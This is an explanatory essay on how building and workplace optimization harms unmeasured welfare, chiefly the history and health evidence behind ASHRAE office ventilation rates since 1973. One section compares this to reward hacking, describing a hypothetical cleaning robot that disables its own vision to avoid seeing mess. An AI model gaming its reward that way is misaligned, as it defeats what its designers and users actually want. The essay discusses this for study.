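# Building and Industrial Optimization That Harms Unmeasured Human Welfare

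## How buildings and plants are given objectives

People who run large buildings, warehouses and factories try to improve particular numbers. An office manager tries to lower the energy bill, a warehouse supervisor to raise the number of packages handled per hour, and a chip maker to raise the share of chips that work. Each of these numbers is an objective, and anyone or anything that repeatedly changes a system to raise or lower one is an optimizer. An optimizer may be software, a manager or a committee that writes engineering standards. Much of this optimization does no harm, and it keeps goods cheap and buildings affordable to heat. But improving an objective can also worsen something it leaves out, such as the supply of fresh air or the condition of workers' backs. AIHA (2023), an American association of workplace-health specialists, recounts that after the oil embargo of 1973–74, some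 owners saved energy in ways that left their buildings short of outdoor air.

### The control loop in a ventilation system

Most automatic control in a building works by a loop that measures a quantity, compares it with a chosen value called the setpoint, acts to close the gap, and then measures again. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating up or down to keep a room at a setpoint of, say, 21°C. It can hold the temperature very steady, but it does not correct the heating's effects on other quantities in the room.

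In a large office the loop acts by moving air. A fan pushes supply air through ducts to the rooms; part of that air comes from outdoors, and part is return air that the system has drawn back out of the rooms. Movable plates called dampers set the mix. In PNNL's *Building Re-Tuning Training Guide*, engineers at a US government laboratory describe how the dampers move together until the blend meets a temperature setpoint. They also show how to work out the outdoor share from three thermometers:

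outdoor share = (mixed air − return air) ÷ (outdoor air − return air)

If the return air is at 22°C, the outdoor air at 2°C and the blend at 18°C, the share of outdoor air in the blend is (18 − 22) ÷ (2 − 22), or 20%.

Bringing in outdoor air uses energy because the building's machinery must usually heat it, or cool and dry it, while return air is already close to room temperature. According to analyses gathered in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Building Ventilation Supporting Information*, raising the outdoor-air rate in offices from 5 to 20 cubic feet per minute (cfm) per person (2.4 to 9.4 litres per second, L/s) adds 0 to 20% to heating and cooling costs, with the largest increases in harsh climates and crowded buildings. Shutting off mechanical ventilation in all existing US commercial buildings would cut their total energy use by a projected 6.5%. The saving from bringing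 in less outdoor air is therefore real but not enormous. It can vanish in mild weather, because when the air outside is cooler than the air inside, opening the dampers wide cools the building with very little energy.

A building's supply of fresh air can fall without anyone deciding to cut it. Many offices hold their temperature by varying how much air the fan delivers, which saves 10–20% of heating, cooling and ventilation costs compared with a constant flow. A training module from the US Environmental Protection Agency, *Heating, Ventilation, and Air-conditioning (HVAC)*, explains how this can reduce the fresh air. Suppose a fifth of the supply air comes from outdoors. On the hottest day the fan delivers 100 units of air, 20 of them fresh. On a mild day 40 units are enough to hold the temperature, and only 8 are fresh, though just as many people are in the office. The module puts the remaining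 outdoor air at about a third of the design volume for most of the year in one passage, and at half to two thirds in another. The temperature stays at its setpoint, so the thermostat doesn't detect the change. The agency adds that separate controls can maintain the outdoor air without raising energy costs.

### The same loop in a workplace

Much of management follows the same loop, with a count of output per hour in place of the thermometer. A supervisor compares the count with a target, then changes the staffing, the target or the way she treats the people who miss it. California's warehouse law, in force since January 2022, defines a quota in almost these terms. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* describes a quota as a speed, number of tasks or amount of material that a worker must meet within a set period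 or risk a penalty such as a bad review, fewer hours or dismissal. The department's example is 200 packages an hour.

Software now runs many of these steps. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, published in full as *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The survey asked about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, from setting schedules to tracking work speed and sanctioning poor performance. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. These figures include plain scheduling programs. Two of the 15 uses track workers' fatigue and their health and safety, so firms can measure strain. However, 27% of the managers who use these tools worried that workers'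 physical and mental health was inadequately protected.

What counts as good output is a choice, and it has changed. The National Research Council's *Indoor Pollutants* (1981) describes how "productivity" first meant the quantity produced, then the cost per unit. It later included quality, after cost-cutting had degraded it, and eventually the burden on workers. Some factories accounted for this burden in their targets through rest allowances. The standard allowance was 10% of the time for personal needs, and one proposed scale added 5–10% for work at ordinary temperatures in very poor air with irritating fumes. Without such an adjustment, output can be a poor guide to how workers are faring. In one clothing factory that the council describes, output hardly varied with the heat, but the workers were paid by the item, so they may not have minded the heat, or they may have minded it and kept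 sewing anyway.

### Objectives, limits and penalties

An employer might judge the manager of an office building by its annual energy bill. The bill is then her objective. It is also a proxy objective, which stands for what people want but covers only part of it. The employer wants a building where people can work well at a reasonable cost, and the bill covers only the cost. The fresh air each person gets and the headaches they develop are unmeasured quantities, meaning things people care about that neither the objective nor its limits include.

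*Economic, Environmental and Health Implications of Enhanced Ventilation in Office Buildings* (MacNaughton, Pegues and colleagues, 2015) reports that building managers have incentives to cut costs, often by reducing ventilation, but no similar incentive to protect health. Managers also tend to overestimate the cost of ventilation. They estimated that doubling the outdoor air from 20 to 40 cfm per person and fitting better filters would cost $100 per occupant, but the modelled cost was under $32 in every climate. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Ventilation Assessment and Action Guide* (2025) notes that owners may see ventilation as an "energy penalty" even though they regard keeping a room at a comfortable temperature as an ordinary service.

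An employer who wants to protect the air can add a limit, a condition the manager must satisfy whatever it does to the bill. A lower limit is a floor. The standard of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, supplies one for offices: 5 cfm per person plus 0.06 cfm per square foot, which at 200 square feet each comes to 17 cfm, or about 8 L/s. Her task becomes:

minimize the energy bill, subject to outdoor air ≥ 8 L/s per person

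Or the employer can charge a penalty, which counts against her when the air falls short:

minimize the energy bill + p × (L/s per person below 8)

These look alike but can lead to very different buildings. MacNaughton and colleagues' model implies that each extra L/s costs about $4 per person a year in Boston and about $1.50 in Albuquerque, in a common type of system without heat recovery. Suppose air below the floor costs the same, and the employer sets the penalty p at $3. In Albuquerque the manager keeps the ventilation running, because cutting it saves less than the penalty. In Boston each L/s she cuts saves about $1 more than the penalty, so on this arithmetic she should shut the ventilation off.

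*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes a similar complaint about the training of neural networks, where engineers often add a requirement to the objective at a fixed weight. The weight sets how much the requirement counts against other goals, but not the level that must be met. Someone can relax a firm requirement by lowering its weight, and the change looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can check a stated level. *Position* still supports using weights for soft preferences, where trade-offs are intended.

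A limit protects only the quantity it is written in. Operators commonly set the minimum for fresh air as a minimum damper opening, typically 10–20%. PNNL warns that the damper signal often differs considerably from the true share of outdoor air, especially at small openings, and that most building control systems do not calculate that share. A wrong mix can go unnoticed because mechanical cooling makes up the difference in temperature. PNNL is mainly concerned that such faults waste energy, and it advises operators to lower the minimum opening if a space gets more outdoor air than it needs.

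### Three ways welfare goes unregistered

A quantity counts as "unmeasured" here if it is missing from the objective and its limits, even if somebody records it. It can be left out in three ways, which call for different repairs.

Sometimes nobody knows about the effect. In 1981 the National Research Council reported growing complaints of irritated eyes, noses and throats in new and renovated offices, and suspected that the cause was low ventilation combined with fumes from new furnishings. It explained that the link is easy to miss because, although some people feel the irritation at once, others feel it only after some hours, still have it long after going home, and may never connect it with the building. Research is the remedy, since an employer cannot set a limit on an effect that nobody has traced.

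In other cases people know of the effect but do not measure it. Researchers have long used the term sick building syndrome for the pattern in those offices, where symptoms such as headache, fatigue and irritated eyes appear at work and ease on leaving. Yet a manager gets a figure for energy with every bill but none for headaches. MacNaughton and colleagues say that incentives for health are missing because occupants' health is harder to characterize than cost. Surveys or sensors could help measure health.

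Sometimes a quantity is well understood but still carries little weight in a decision. The green-building rating LEED offered designers optional credits for saving energy and for supplying 30% more outdoor air than the standard requires. Designers could calculate the outdoor-air rate, but MacNaughton and colleagues report that under the 2009 version, only 40% of new buildings and 23% of existing ones earned the ventilation credit, because designers preferred the energy credits. That does not show that anyone fell ill. A better sensor would not have changed the designers' preference, because the rating rules themselves needed to change.

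### Externalities, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Three established ideas are similar to the unmeasured harm described here. The first is the externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides. A landlord creates an externality by reducing ventilation and giving the tenants' staff headaches. But a company that occupies its own building can make the same cut and bear the loss itself. MacNaughton and colleagues estimate that doubling the outdoor air costs less than $40 per person a year and yields $6,500 in productivity. The productivity figure is uncertain because it rests on 24 people's scores in a decision-making test, which the researchers converted into differences in salary, and one of the researchers worked for a maker of ventilation equipment. Still, even if the benefit were a hundredth of that estimate, the company would lose more in productivity than it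 saved on ventilation, with no outsider involved. Externalities can also be measured, as when a factory records all its smoke emissions but continues to emit them.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Carbon dioxide in a building is an example. People exhale it, so operators use it as a rough gauge of how much outdoor air a room gets. Once a controller reduces the outdoor air supply until the reading just meets its target, operators can no longer take an acceptable reading as a sign that the room gets more outdoor air than it needs. The manager's energy bill is a different case, because it remains an accurate record of energy spending however hard she tries to lower it, and it never measured air quality.

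Reward hacking, in its older sense, means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) distinguishes it from negative side effects, using an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot knocks over a vase because the direct route is faster, it has caused a side effect, since its objective did not include vases. It has hacked its reward if it switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess. The manager who closes the damper has caused a side effect, like the robot that knocks over the vase. To hack her objective, she would have to do something like route half the bill to another department.

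Later writers use the term more broadly. *Reward hacking* in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers any case in which optimizing an imperfect proxy lowers performance on the true goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that adds a baseline. They start from a proxy that correlates with the true goal under some reference way of acting, and call it hackable if:

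true value of the policy that is best by the proxy < true value of the reference policy

By that standard, the manager's savings would count as hacking if the building served people worse overall than before, even though she cheated nobody. The narrower sense is more useful for buildings and plants because it distinguishes someone who cheats from someone who does exactly what the employer asked. There are theoretical results on the second situation too. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), for example, reports a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent under-invests in qualities its evaluation omits.

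### Four questions for a case

It is easy to tell a story in which a greedy number hurts people, and harder to show that it happened. A documented case should answer four questions:

1. What did the optimizer raise or lower?
2. What did the objective and its limits leave out, and was the effect unknown, unmeasured or ignored?
3. What evidence shows that people came to harm?
4. How did the harm come to light?

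The third question is usually the hardest. Some people in every office building report symptoms of sick building syndrome, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, so complaints prove little until someone compares them with complaints from another building, or from the same building under different ventilation. Even a comparison can be misleading. When the US Army brought air-conditioned field hospitals to Vietnam, patients survived more often and left sooner, but people disagreed about whether to credit the cooling or the staffing. An experiment that changes only the air, without telling the occupants, provides much stronger evidence than complaints or comparisons like this one.

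The fourth question matters because it can't be answered from the control loop's own data. An energy meter, for example, doesn't detect headaches. People have to learn of the harm some other way, such as from a complaint, an injury log or a visiting researcher's measurements. How they learned of it gives some idea of how long the harm could have gone on and how many similar cases nobody has found.

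## Leaving a quantity out: office ventilation after 1973

ASHRAE's current minimum for fresh air in a typical office, about 17 cfm per person, came out of fifty years of argument. In 1975 the society told designers to save energy by supplying the least outdoor air that its ventilation standard allowed, which for some kinds of room was only 5 cfm per person. Many writers have since blamed that rate for sick building syndrome. The harm is much harder to establish than the history of the rule, because hardly anyone has studied office workers at 5 cfm.

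### How the minimum became the target

ASHRAE's first ventilation standard, *Standard 62-73* (1973), gave a minimum and a recommended rate of outdoor air for each type of room. Its stated purpose was to preserve occupants' health, safety and well-being. A designer who cleaned and recirculated the air could supply less outdoor air than the listed rate, but never less than 5 cfm (2.4 L/s) per person.

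Later summaries disagree about the dates and the rates. The best guide is John Janssen, a retired Honeywell engineer who was vice-chairman of the committee for the 1981 edition and chaired the one for the 1989 edition. According to his *Ventilation for acceptable indoor air quality* (1989), the 1973 standard covered 140 room uses. The lowest minimum was 5 cfm, and some minimums were as high as 30. For most of the "clean" uses with a 5 cfm minimum, the recommended rate was 7–10 cfm.

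ASHRAE's first energy standard followed in 1975. Both it and its 1980 revision specified the minimum ventilation rates, as the foreword to ASHRAE's *Ventilation for Acceptable Indoor Air Quality* (1989) confirms. The energy standard moved designers from the right-hand column of the ventilation standard to the minimums in the left-hand column, without changing any of the numbers.

Except in mild weather, a designer who wants to save energy has no reason to exceed the minimum ventilation rate. When designers aimed for the higher recommended rate, a mistake in the minimum did little damage because few people worked in buildings ventilated at that level. Once designers aimed for the minimum, any mistake in it affected every new building that followed the rule. Those buildings also lacked the margin that the recommended rate had provided against hazards the committee had not thought of.

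The law may have given designers another reason to provide only the minimum ventilation. According to BuildingGreen's *Ventilation Standards in Public Review Stage*, legal circles treated the 1989 edition as the "standard-of-care" for designers when a building's air made people ill. Designers who met the minimum therefore had a defence, and providing more ventilation mainly made the building more expensive.

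### The 1978 review

ASHRAE reviews its standards every five years, and a new committee took up the ventilation standard in 1978. By then the energy standard depended on the minimum rates, and Janssen writes that one of the committee's objectives was to justify them. The committee found no technical data to suggest that 5 cfm was too little in a room with no tobacco smoke or other significant source of contaminants, and it kept the rate.

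How much weight a lack of data deserves depends on whether anyone had looked. Suppose that 5 cfm did make people ill. The energy standard was only three years old in 1978, and comparing illness in tight and leaky buildings takes years of medical records. The committee would probably have found nothing in that case too. In symbols:

P(no data | 5 cfm is harmful) ≈ P(no data | 5 cfm is safe)

When the two probabilities are about equal, finding no data should hardly change anyone's mind, so the committee's starting point decides the outcome. If it had started from the recommended rates and asked for evidence that 5 cfm was safe, the same lack of data would have been a reason to stay at 7–10 cfm.

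One kind of evidence, from studies of smell, supported 5 cfm. People stop noticing body odour after some minutes in a room. *Rationale for Ventilation Rate Requirements in ASHRAE Standard 62-1999* (2000) reviews experiments in which about 5 cfm per person satisfied 80% of people already in the room, though visitors needed more. An engineer who asked the occupants of a meeting room about the air could easily have concluded that it was fine.

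The committee's proviso that a room have no significant source of contaminants besides its occupants also mattered, because offices usually have others. Janssen noted in 1989 that carpets, furniture, cleaning products and plastics in electronic equipment all give off vapours.

The 1981 edition that came out of this review had two tiers. An office needed 5 cfm per person if its occupants did not smoke and 20 if they did. The committee meant everyone in an office with smokers to get 20 cfm. But some designers reasoned that if a third of the occupants smoked, they could average the two rates:

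(1/3 × 20) + (2/3 × 5) = 10 cfm per person

That is half of the intended amount. Other designers, working on buildings that had no tenants yet, assumed nobody would smoke and saved money on cooling equipment. When smokers moved in, the buildings could not supply the air they needed. Janssen calls both practices misuse. In each case the designer chose a cheaper reading of the rule, and the people who later worked in the building had no say.

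### The 1989 edition

ASHRAE began revising the standard again in 1983, and the 1989 edition tripled the lowest permitted rate to 15 cfm per person and required 20 for offices. The new evidence was again mostly about smell, but this time it came from visitors. Janssen (1992), in *Working with ANSI/ASHRAE Standard 62-1989*, describes experiments at Yale and the Technical University of Denmark in which people walked into an occupied room from odour-free air and judged it. It took 15 cfm per person for 80% of them to find the air acceptable. In a separate study, occupants getting about 10 cfm felt up to 2°C warmer and found the air stuffier. These complaints went away at 15 cfm.

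So the number tripled largely because the committee consulted people as they entered instead of people already at their desks. Visitors are probably better judges of the air because their noses have not yet adapted to it, but they still cannot smell viruses or many harmful gases.

ASHRAE's 1989 ventilation standard sets two tests for acceptable air: it must contain no known contaminants at levels that recognized authorities consider harmful, and at least 80% of the people exposed to it must not express dissatisfaction. Authorities had set no limits for many indoor contaminants, so acceptability depended mostly on the second test. ASHRAE was fairly open about what the standard could not do. The foreword warns that the standard "does not, and cannot, ensure the avoidance of all possible adverse health effects". It also says that saving energy and achieving acceptable air "appear to imply a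 compromise", which the committee tried to strike.

In 1989 Janssen also credited a study of infections in Army barracks with helping to persuade the committee. That study appeared in April 1988, but the committee had already proposed the 15 cfm minimum in a public draft, which Janssen and Grimsrud presented in *Ventilation Standard Draft Out for Review* in November 1986. Janssen's 1992 article correctly states that the committee based the rate on smell and that the barracks study reinforced it.

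### The Army barracks study

The best evidence that a tight building can make people physically ill comes from soldiers. In the early 1980s meningitis was increasing among recruits at Fort Benning in Georgia, and the Army sent investigators in late 1983. They noticed that nearly all the cases were in the training brigade that lived in a new barracks complex. That brigade also had more acute respiratory disease than the other training brigade, which lived in wooden barracks from the Second World War, and the investigators suspected poor ventilation. Driggers (1989) describes the investigation in *A Study to Determine if a Difference Exists Among the Cumulative Incidence* as background to his own research at another Army post.

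An army is better placed than most organizations to discover such a thing, because it houses similar young people in different buildings and keeps central records of who goes to hospital. An office landlord has no such records, since employees who catch a cold at work stay at home.

Brundage, Scott and colleagues (1988) then followed basic trainees at four Army training centres for 47 months and compared rates of respiratory disease with fever in modern and old barracks. The old barracks, from the 1940s and 1950s, had window and ceiling fans. The modern ones, from the late 1970s and 1980s, had air conditioning that recirculated 95% of the air. The risk was 45% higher in the modern barracks, and more than double during some epidemics. The researchers estimated that 2,663 fewer recruits would have gone to hospital if all of them had lived in old barracks, according to a 1988 report in the Deseret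 News.

Nobody measured how much outdoor air the recruits got. In 1989 Janssen worked it out from a reported air supply of 36 cfm per person:

- modern barracks: 5% outdoor air × 36 = 1.8 cfm per person
- old barracks: up to 40% outdoor air × 36 = 14.4 cfm per person

Three years later Janssen instead estimated 5 cfm or lower for the new barracks and 15 or higher for the old, based on how leaky each kind of building was likely to be. The gap between the barracks was thus between threefold and eightfold. On the 1989 estimate, ventilation in the new barracks was far below even the 1981 standard, so the study would not directly test a building that complied with it.

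The recruits' risk rose by less than half. If they had caught these diseases only from germs mixed through the whole room, an eighth of the fresh air should have meant about eight times the exposure. Perhaps the true difference in airflow was smaller, or perhaps much of the disease spread at close range between neighbouring beds, where ventilation has little effect.

Some evidence points the other way. Driggers studied recruits who began training at Fort Jackson in South Carolina between January and March 1985, in three kinds of barracks. The wooden wartime barracks, which should have been the leakiest, had the highest rate of hospital admission for acute respiratory disease. The modern complexes came next, and barracks from the early 1960s had the lowest rate. The order was the same for men and women, but the differences were statistically significant only for men. Driggers also cites a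 1983 study of three barracks types at Fort Knox that found no significant difference.

These studies were smaller and shorter than the one by Brundage and colleagues, and they did not measure airflow either. They do show how many other things could separate one barracks from another:

- **Vaccination.** At Fort Jackson men received a vaccine against adenovirus, a major cause of illness in recruits, and women did not.
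- **Crowding.** In a Navy and Marine Corps study from the 1960s, sailors in 74-man rooms at first had significantly more admissions than Marines in huts of about 20. The Marines' rate went up when they moved into larger groups.
- **Diagnosis.** Fort Jackson's hospital had no written definition of acute respiratory disease, and the choice of code often fell to a records clerk.

Admissions at Fort Jackson fell from 8.3% of trainees in fiscal year 1983 to 3.1% in 1984, a bigger change than the difference Brundage and colleagues found between barracks. The Army had begun vaccinating year-round in 1983, which may explain part of the fall. The fall would not distort a comparison between barracks within the same month, unless the barracks differed in who lived there.

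The modern barracks probably spread more disease, given the length of the study and its agreement with the findings from Fort Benning. It is uncertain how much of the extra disease came from the lack of fresh air. A later review of ways to prevent respiratory disease in the military, *Selected nonvaccine interventions*, found only two studies that supported more ventilation and called for controlled trials.

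### Did low ventilation cause sick building syndrome?

Offices are less crowded than barracks, and their occupants usually complain of headaches and sore eyes. *The sick building syndrome* gives the popular account that the oil embargo, which it dates to 1970 instead of 1973, led designers to make buildings more airtight and cut ventilation to 5 cfm per person, and that this proved inadequate for health and comfort. But 5 cfm was the lowest figure in a long table, and not every building adopted it.

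Reports of sick buildings began in the mid-1970s, as owners reduced outdoor air, so the timing is consistent with reduced ventilation as a cause. But in the same period, builders were putting up offices with sealed windows and filling them with new synthetic materials and, before long, computers. Because a comparison of old and new offices cannot separate these causes, isolating the effect of ventilation takes an experiment that changes only the air.

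A team at McGill University in Montreal ran an experiment on office ventilation. *The Effect of Varying Levels of Outdoor Ventilation on Symptoms*, by Menzies, Tamblyn and colleagues, describes the first two buildings, both modern offices with sealed windows and no history of unusual complaints. For six weeks in the spring of 1990, engineers set the outdoor air supply to either 20 or 50 cubic feet per minute per person each Friday afternoon, in random order within each pair of weeks. The following Wednesday or Thursday, workers filled in a questionnaire about that day's symptoms. Neither the workers nor the researchers who dealt with them knew the setting. Of 840 eligible workers, 740 took part.

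The workers could not tell when the air had changed, and their symptoms did not change with it. In the newer building, where the two settings produced clearly different air, an average of 41% of respondents had symptoms in the 20 cfm weeks and 41% in the 50 cfm weeks. The researchers also compared each worker with himself or herself across each pair of weeks, using an odds ratio:

odds ratio = workers with symptoms only at 20 cfm ÷ workers with symptoms only at 50 cfm

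In the last pair of weeks, 14.9% had symptoms only at the lower rate and 10.8% only at the higher one, a ratio of about 1.4. In the first pair, the figures were 12.0% and 14.5%, a ratio of 0.8. Across all the comparisons, the ratios ranged from 0.7 to 1.6, and none differed reliably from 1. *The effect of varying levels of outdoor-air-supply on the symptoms* (1993) reported the same result for the full trial in four buildings.

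The trial had weaknesses. A week may be too short for some effects to develop. In the older building, air leaking through the walls made the difference between the two settings smaller than the engineers intended. Symptoms also declined over the six weeks at both settings. The researchers could not explain the decline, though they wondered whether the Montreal spring was responsible. Randomizing the order of the settings guards against that kind of drift. The trial is still much the best evidence available on the question it tested.

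It conflicts with *Quantitative relationship of sick building syndrome symptoms with ventilation rates*, in which William Fisk and colleagues pooled published studies of office workers. They calculated how fast symptoms changed with ventilation in each study, then fitted a curve through the results, giving larger studies more weight. On that curve, symptoms increase by about 23% as ventilation drops from 10 to 5 L/s per person, and decrease by about 29% as it rises from 10 to 25.

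The rise from 10 to 25 L/s is almost the same as the change in Montreal, from 20 to 50 cfm, or about 9 to 24 L/s. If the curve applied there, symptoms in the newer building should have fallen from 41% to roughly 29%, but they did not fall. The curve is an average, and the researchers caution that individual buildings may differ from it. Another possibility is that some of the pooled studies compared different groups of workers in different buildings. Menzies and colleagues had criticized earlier research for this, since the groups may differ in ways unrelated to air.

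A large American survey shows how fragile such comparisons can be. In its BASE project, the Environmental Protection Agency studied 100 representative office buildings and 4,326 of their workers between 1994 and 1998. In *Ventilation (estimated three ways) and building-related symptoms in U.S. office buildings*, Mendell, Lei-Gomez and Apte analysed the 87 buildings for which they had three separate estimates of ventilation. One came from the peak indoor carbon dioxide level, one from the air speed at the outdoor intake, and one from the airflow combined with the share of outdoor air in it.

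The results for chest symptoms, such as wheezing, depended on how ventilation was estimated. When it was estimated from peak carbon dioxide, workers in buildings with 10–13 L/s had about half the odds of chest symptoms of those in buildings below 10 L/s. By the intake method, the odds were only slightly lower, and the difference could be due to chance. But by the third method, buildings with 10–24 L/s had 74% higher odds of chest symptoms than the least ventilated ones. Mendell and colleagues say it is impossible to know which estimate is most accurate. Stuffy noses and sore throats were less common at higher ventilation by all three methods, but in most categories the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Overall, the survey is weak evidence that more ventilation helps.

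Donald Milton and two colleagues avoided questionnaires altogether and looked at time cards. Milton, Glencross and Walters (2000), in *Risk of Sick Leave Associated with Outdoor Air Supply Rate*, examined the sick leave of 3,720 hourly employees of Polaroid, the camera company, in 40 buildings in Massachusetts during 1994. An industrial hygienist at the company rated the ventilation of each floor as moderate, about 25 cfm per person, or high, about 50. Among office workers, short-term sick leave was 53% higher on the floors with moderate ventilation, after adjustment for age, sex, crowding and other factors. If the air was the cause, then it accounted for about a third of the short-term sick leave on those floors:

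(1.53 − 1) ÷ 1.53 ≈ 35%

or between 1.2 and 1.9 days per person a year.

This contradicts the Montreal trial less directly than it may seem to, because a cold is a different outcome from a headache that goes away in the evening. Milton and colleagues suspected airborne infection. They reasoned that if irritation had been the cause, the floors with more sick leave should also have had more complaints about the air. Adjusting for complaints should then have weakened the link, but it did not.

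There are still reasons to doubt the result. The effect is about as large as that of vaccinating healthy workers against influenza, which is a lot to expect from doubling a ventilation rate that already met the standard. In the analysis of total sick leave, crowded floors had about half as much leave as others. This is the opposite of what one would expect if infection caused the absences, and it suggests that the floors differed in ways the data did not capture. The airflow ratings were also one expert's judgement, supported by measurements on some of the floors. Milton and colleagues called for experiments to confirm the result.

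### Why a trial at 20 cfm cannot clear 5

Menzies and colleagues concluded from Montreal that 20 cfm was an adequate minimum. It would be a mistake to conclude that 5 cfm had been adequate too. In a well-mixed room with a steady source of pollution, the level indoors settles at

indoor level − outdoor level = emission per person ÷ outdoor air per person

Halving the fresh air doubles the excess, so losing one cfm raises it more when the rate is already low. The table applies the formula to the rates in this history, with the excess at 50 cfm set to 1.

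| Outdoor air per person | Where the rate comes from | Excess pollution indoors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cfm | Higher setting in Montreal | 1 |
| 20 cfm | Lower setting in Montreal; offices in the 1989 edition | 2.5 |
| 15 cfm | Lowest rate in the 1989 edition | 3.3 |
| 5 cfm | Offices without smokers in the 1981 edition | 10 |
| 1.8 cfm | Modern barracks, on Janssen's 1989 estimate | 28 |

Cutting ventilation from 50 to 20 cfm adds 1.5 units of pollution, while cutting it from 20 to 5 adds 7.5, five times as much. Even if symptoms rose linearly with pollution, an effect too small to detect in the Montreal trial could be substantial at 5 cfm. If symptoms begin only above some threshold, the trial could have found no effect even if people at 5 cfm suffered badly. The trial did not measure infection at either setting.

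The other office studies do not fill the gap. Fisk's figures go no lower than 5 litres per second, which is more than 10 cfm. Because the two units are easy to confuse, the pooled analysis can be mistaken for a test of the old 5 cfm standard. BASE had few or no buildings below 5 L/s, and Polaroid's moderate floors had 25 cfm. By the time researchers took measurements, American offices had mostly moved away from 5 cfm, if they had ever used it. No one seems to know how many offices ran at that rate in 1978, since leaky walls could have brought in more air and faulty dampers less.

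The popular claim is too simple, because a shortage of fresh air cannot be the whole explanation for the syndrome. Around 40% of the workers in the newer Montreal building reported symptoms while getting 50 cfm, ten times the rate that supposedly caused the problem. In that trial the best predictor of symptoms was how workers rated their surroundings, although having a headache may also lead people to rate their office worse. The weaker claim that 5 cfm made symptoms more common is quite plausible given Fisk's curve and the arithmetic of dilution, but it has not been tested.

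### What the saving was worth

The energy savings from lower ventilation were modest. Eto and Meyer of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory simulated a typical office building in ten American and three Canadian cities. Janssen reports that they found raising outdoor air from 5 to 20 cfm per person would increase the building's energy costs by less than 5%. The laboratory's later figure of up to 20% is higher because it counts only heating and cooling, while the 5% figure also includes lights and equipment.

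Polaroid's accounts make it possible to put this in dollars. Extra outdoor air cost the company $3.22 per cfm a year, so supplying 5 cfm in place of 20 would have saved about $48 per person:

15 cfm × $3.22 ≈ $48 a year

Milton and colleagues put the cost of employing a Polaroid worker at $40 an hour. At that rate, losing an hour and a quarter of work per employee each year to reduced ventilation would cancel the entire saving. For the average American worker of the time, at about $20 an hour, the figure is a little under two and a half hours. Milton and colleagues estimated that the sick leave attributable to supplying 25 cfm instead of 50 cost $480 per employee a year, or twelve hours at $40 an hour. Even a tenth of that would cancel the saving, assuming that cutting ventilation from 20 to 5 cfm does at least as much harm as cutting it from 50 to 25.

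They also extended the estimate to all 93.5 million full-time workers in the United States and arrived at $22.8 billion in lost productivity a year. That figure is much less reliable because it depends on assuming that the association is causal, that it holds in every kind of workplace, and that everyone gets the recommended amount of air.

More ventilation has drawbacks that an energy simulation leaves out. A building in a humid climate has to dry the air it brings in, and mould can grow if its equipment can't dry the air enough. Outdoor air may carry ozone and soot. A builder also has to buy a larger cooling plant, the expense some designers were avoiding under the 1981 edition. These are decent arguments against very high rates, but they hardly justify 5 cfm in an ordinary office. Nobody has proved that 5 cfm hurt anyone, but it still looks like a bad choice because the known gain was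 small and the people who accepted the risk had no estimate of its size.

### Odour, health and the current standard

The 1989 rates were controversial from the start, and a new committee began work on them in January 1992. Andrew Persily of the US standards institute NIST, who served on the committee, recounts that its complete 1996 draft drew about 8,000 public comments. Most were duplicates from organized campaigns against parts of the draft. In *The Revision of Standard 62* (2002), he explains that ASHRAE then set the draft aside and began to amend the standard piece by piece. In 1999 it removed a note that the rates could accommodate "a moderate amount of smoking", because health authorities had identified secondhand smoke as a significant risk.

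The same process led to the present formula for offices, which adds an amount for the floor area to the amount per person because furniture and carpets pollute even when nobody is around. The change slightly lowered the total in many kinds of room, and lowered it most in crowded ones. An office with only 100 square feet per person now needs 11 cfm per person, compared with 20 under the 1989 edition.

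That feature fits poorly with the BASE data. Mendell and colleagues asked whether crowded offices can manage with less air per person, as the formula implies. They found that symptoms were more common in denser offices even when ventilation per person was the same. They could not explain this, and something else about crowded workplaces may be responsible, but the result does not support supplying less air per person.

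Joseph Allen, who studies healthy buildings at Harvard, has made the broadest criticism. *Recommitting to Ventilation Standards for Healthy Indoor Air Quality* (Harvard Healthy Buildings, 2025) summarizes an October 2024 commentary in which Allen argues that engineers once aimed for 30 cfm per person for health reasons. ASHRAE's 1973 standard cut this by half or more, based partly on controlling body odour, and Allen dates "the birth of the sick building era" to that change. Allen wants a return to 30 cfm, a target that more than 40 international experts also proposed in *Science* in 2024.

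Allen is largely right about odour. Janssen's own account shows that the 1989 minimum was based on how the air smelled to visitors. According to Refrigeration and Aircon's *Navigating the complex landscape of ventilation*, Persily has said that the later committee relied on studies of body odour going back to the 1930s and a great deal of debate. *On the Development of Health-Based Ventilation Guidelines* reaches the same judgement about both European and American standards. ASHRAE has disputed the charge that it neglects health. A committee of its board concluded in 2000 that its standards "should and do consider health impacts".

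The case for 30 cfm in particular is weaker. It is about 14 L/s, within the range where the BASE data suggested a possible benefit, but it is also between the two Montreal settings, and switching between those did not change symptoms. *Reducing burden of disease from residential indoor air exposures in Europe*, which criticizes comfort-based rules as Allen does, describes the direct evidence on ventilation and health as "quite limited". Reducing infection is probably the best reason to go above the current rates, but it is also the effect researchers have studied least in offices.

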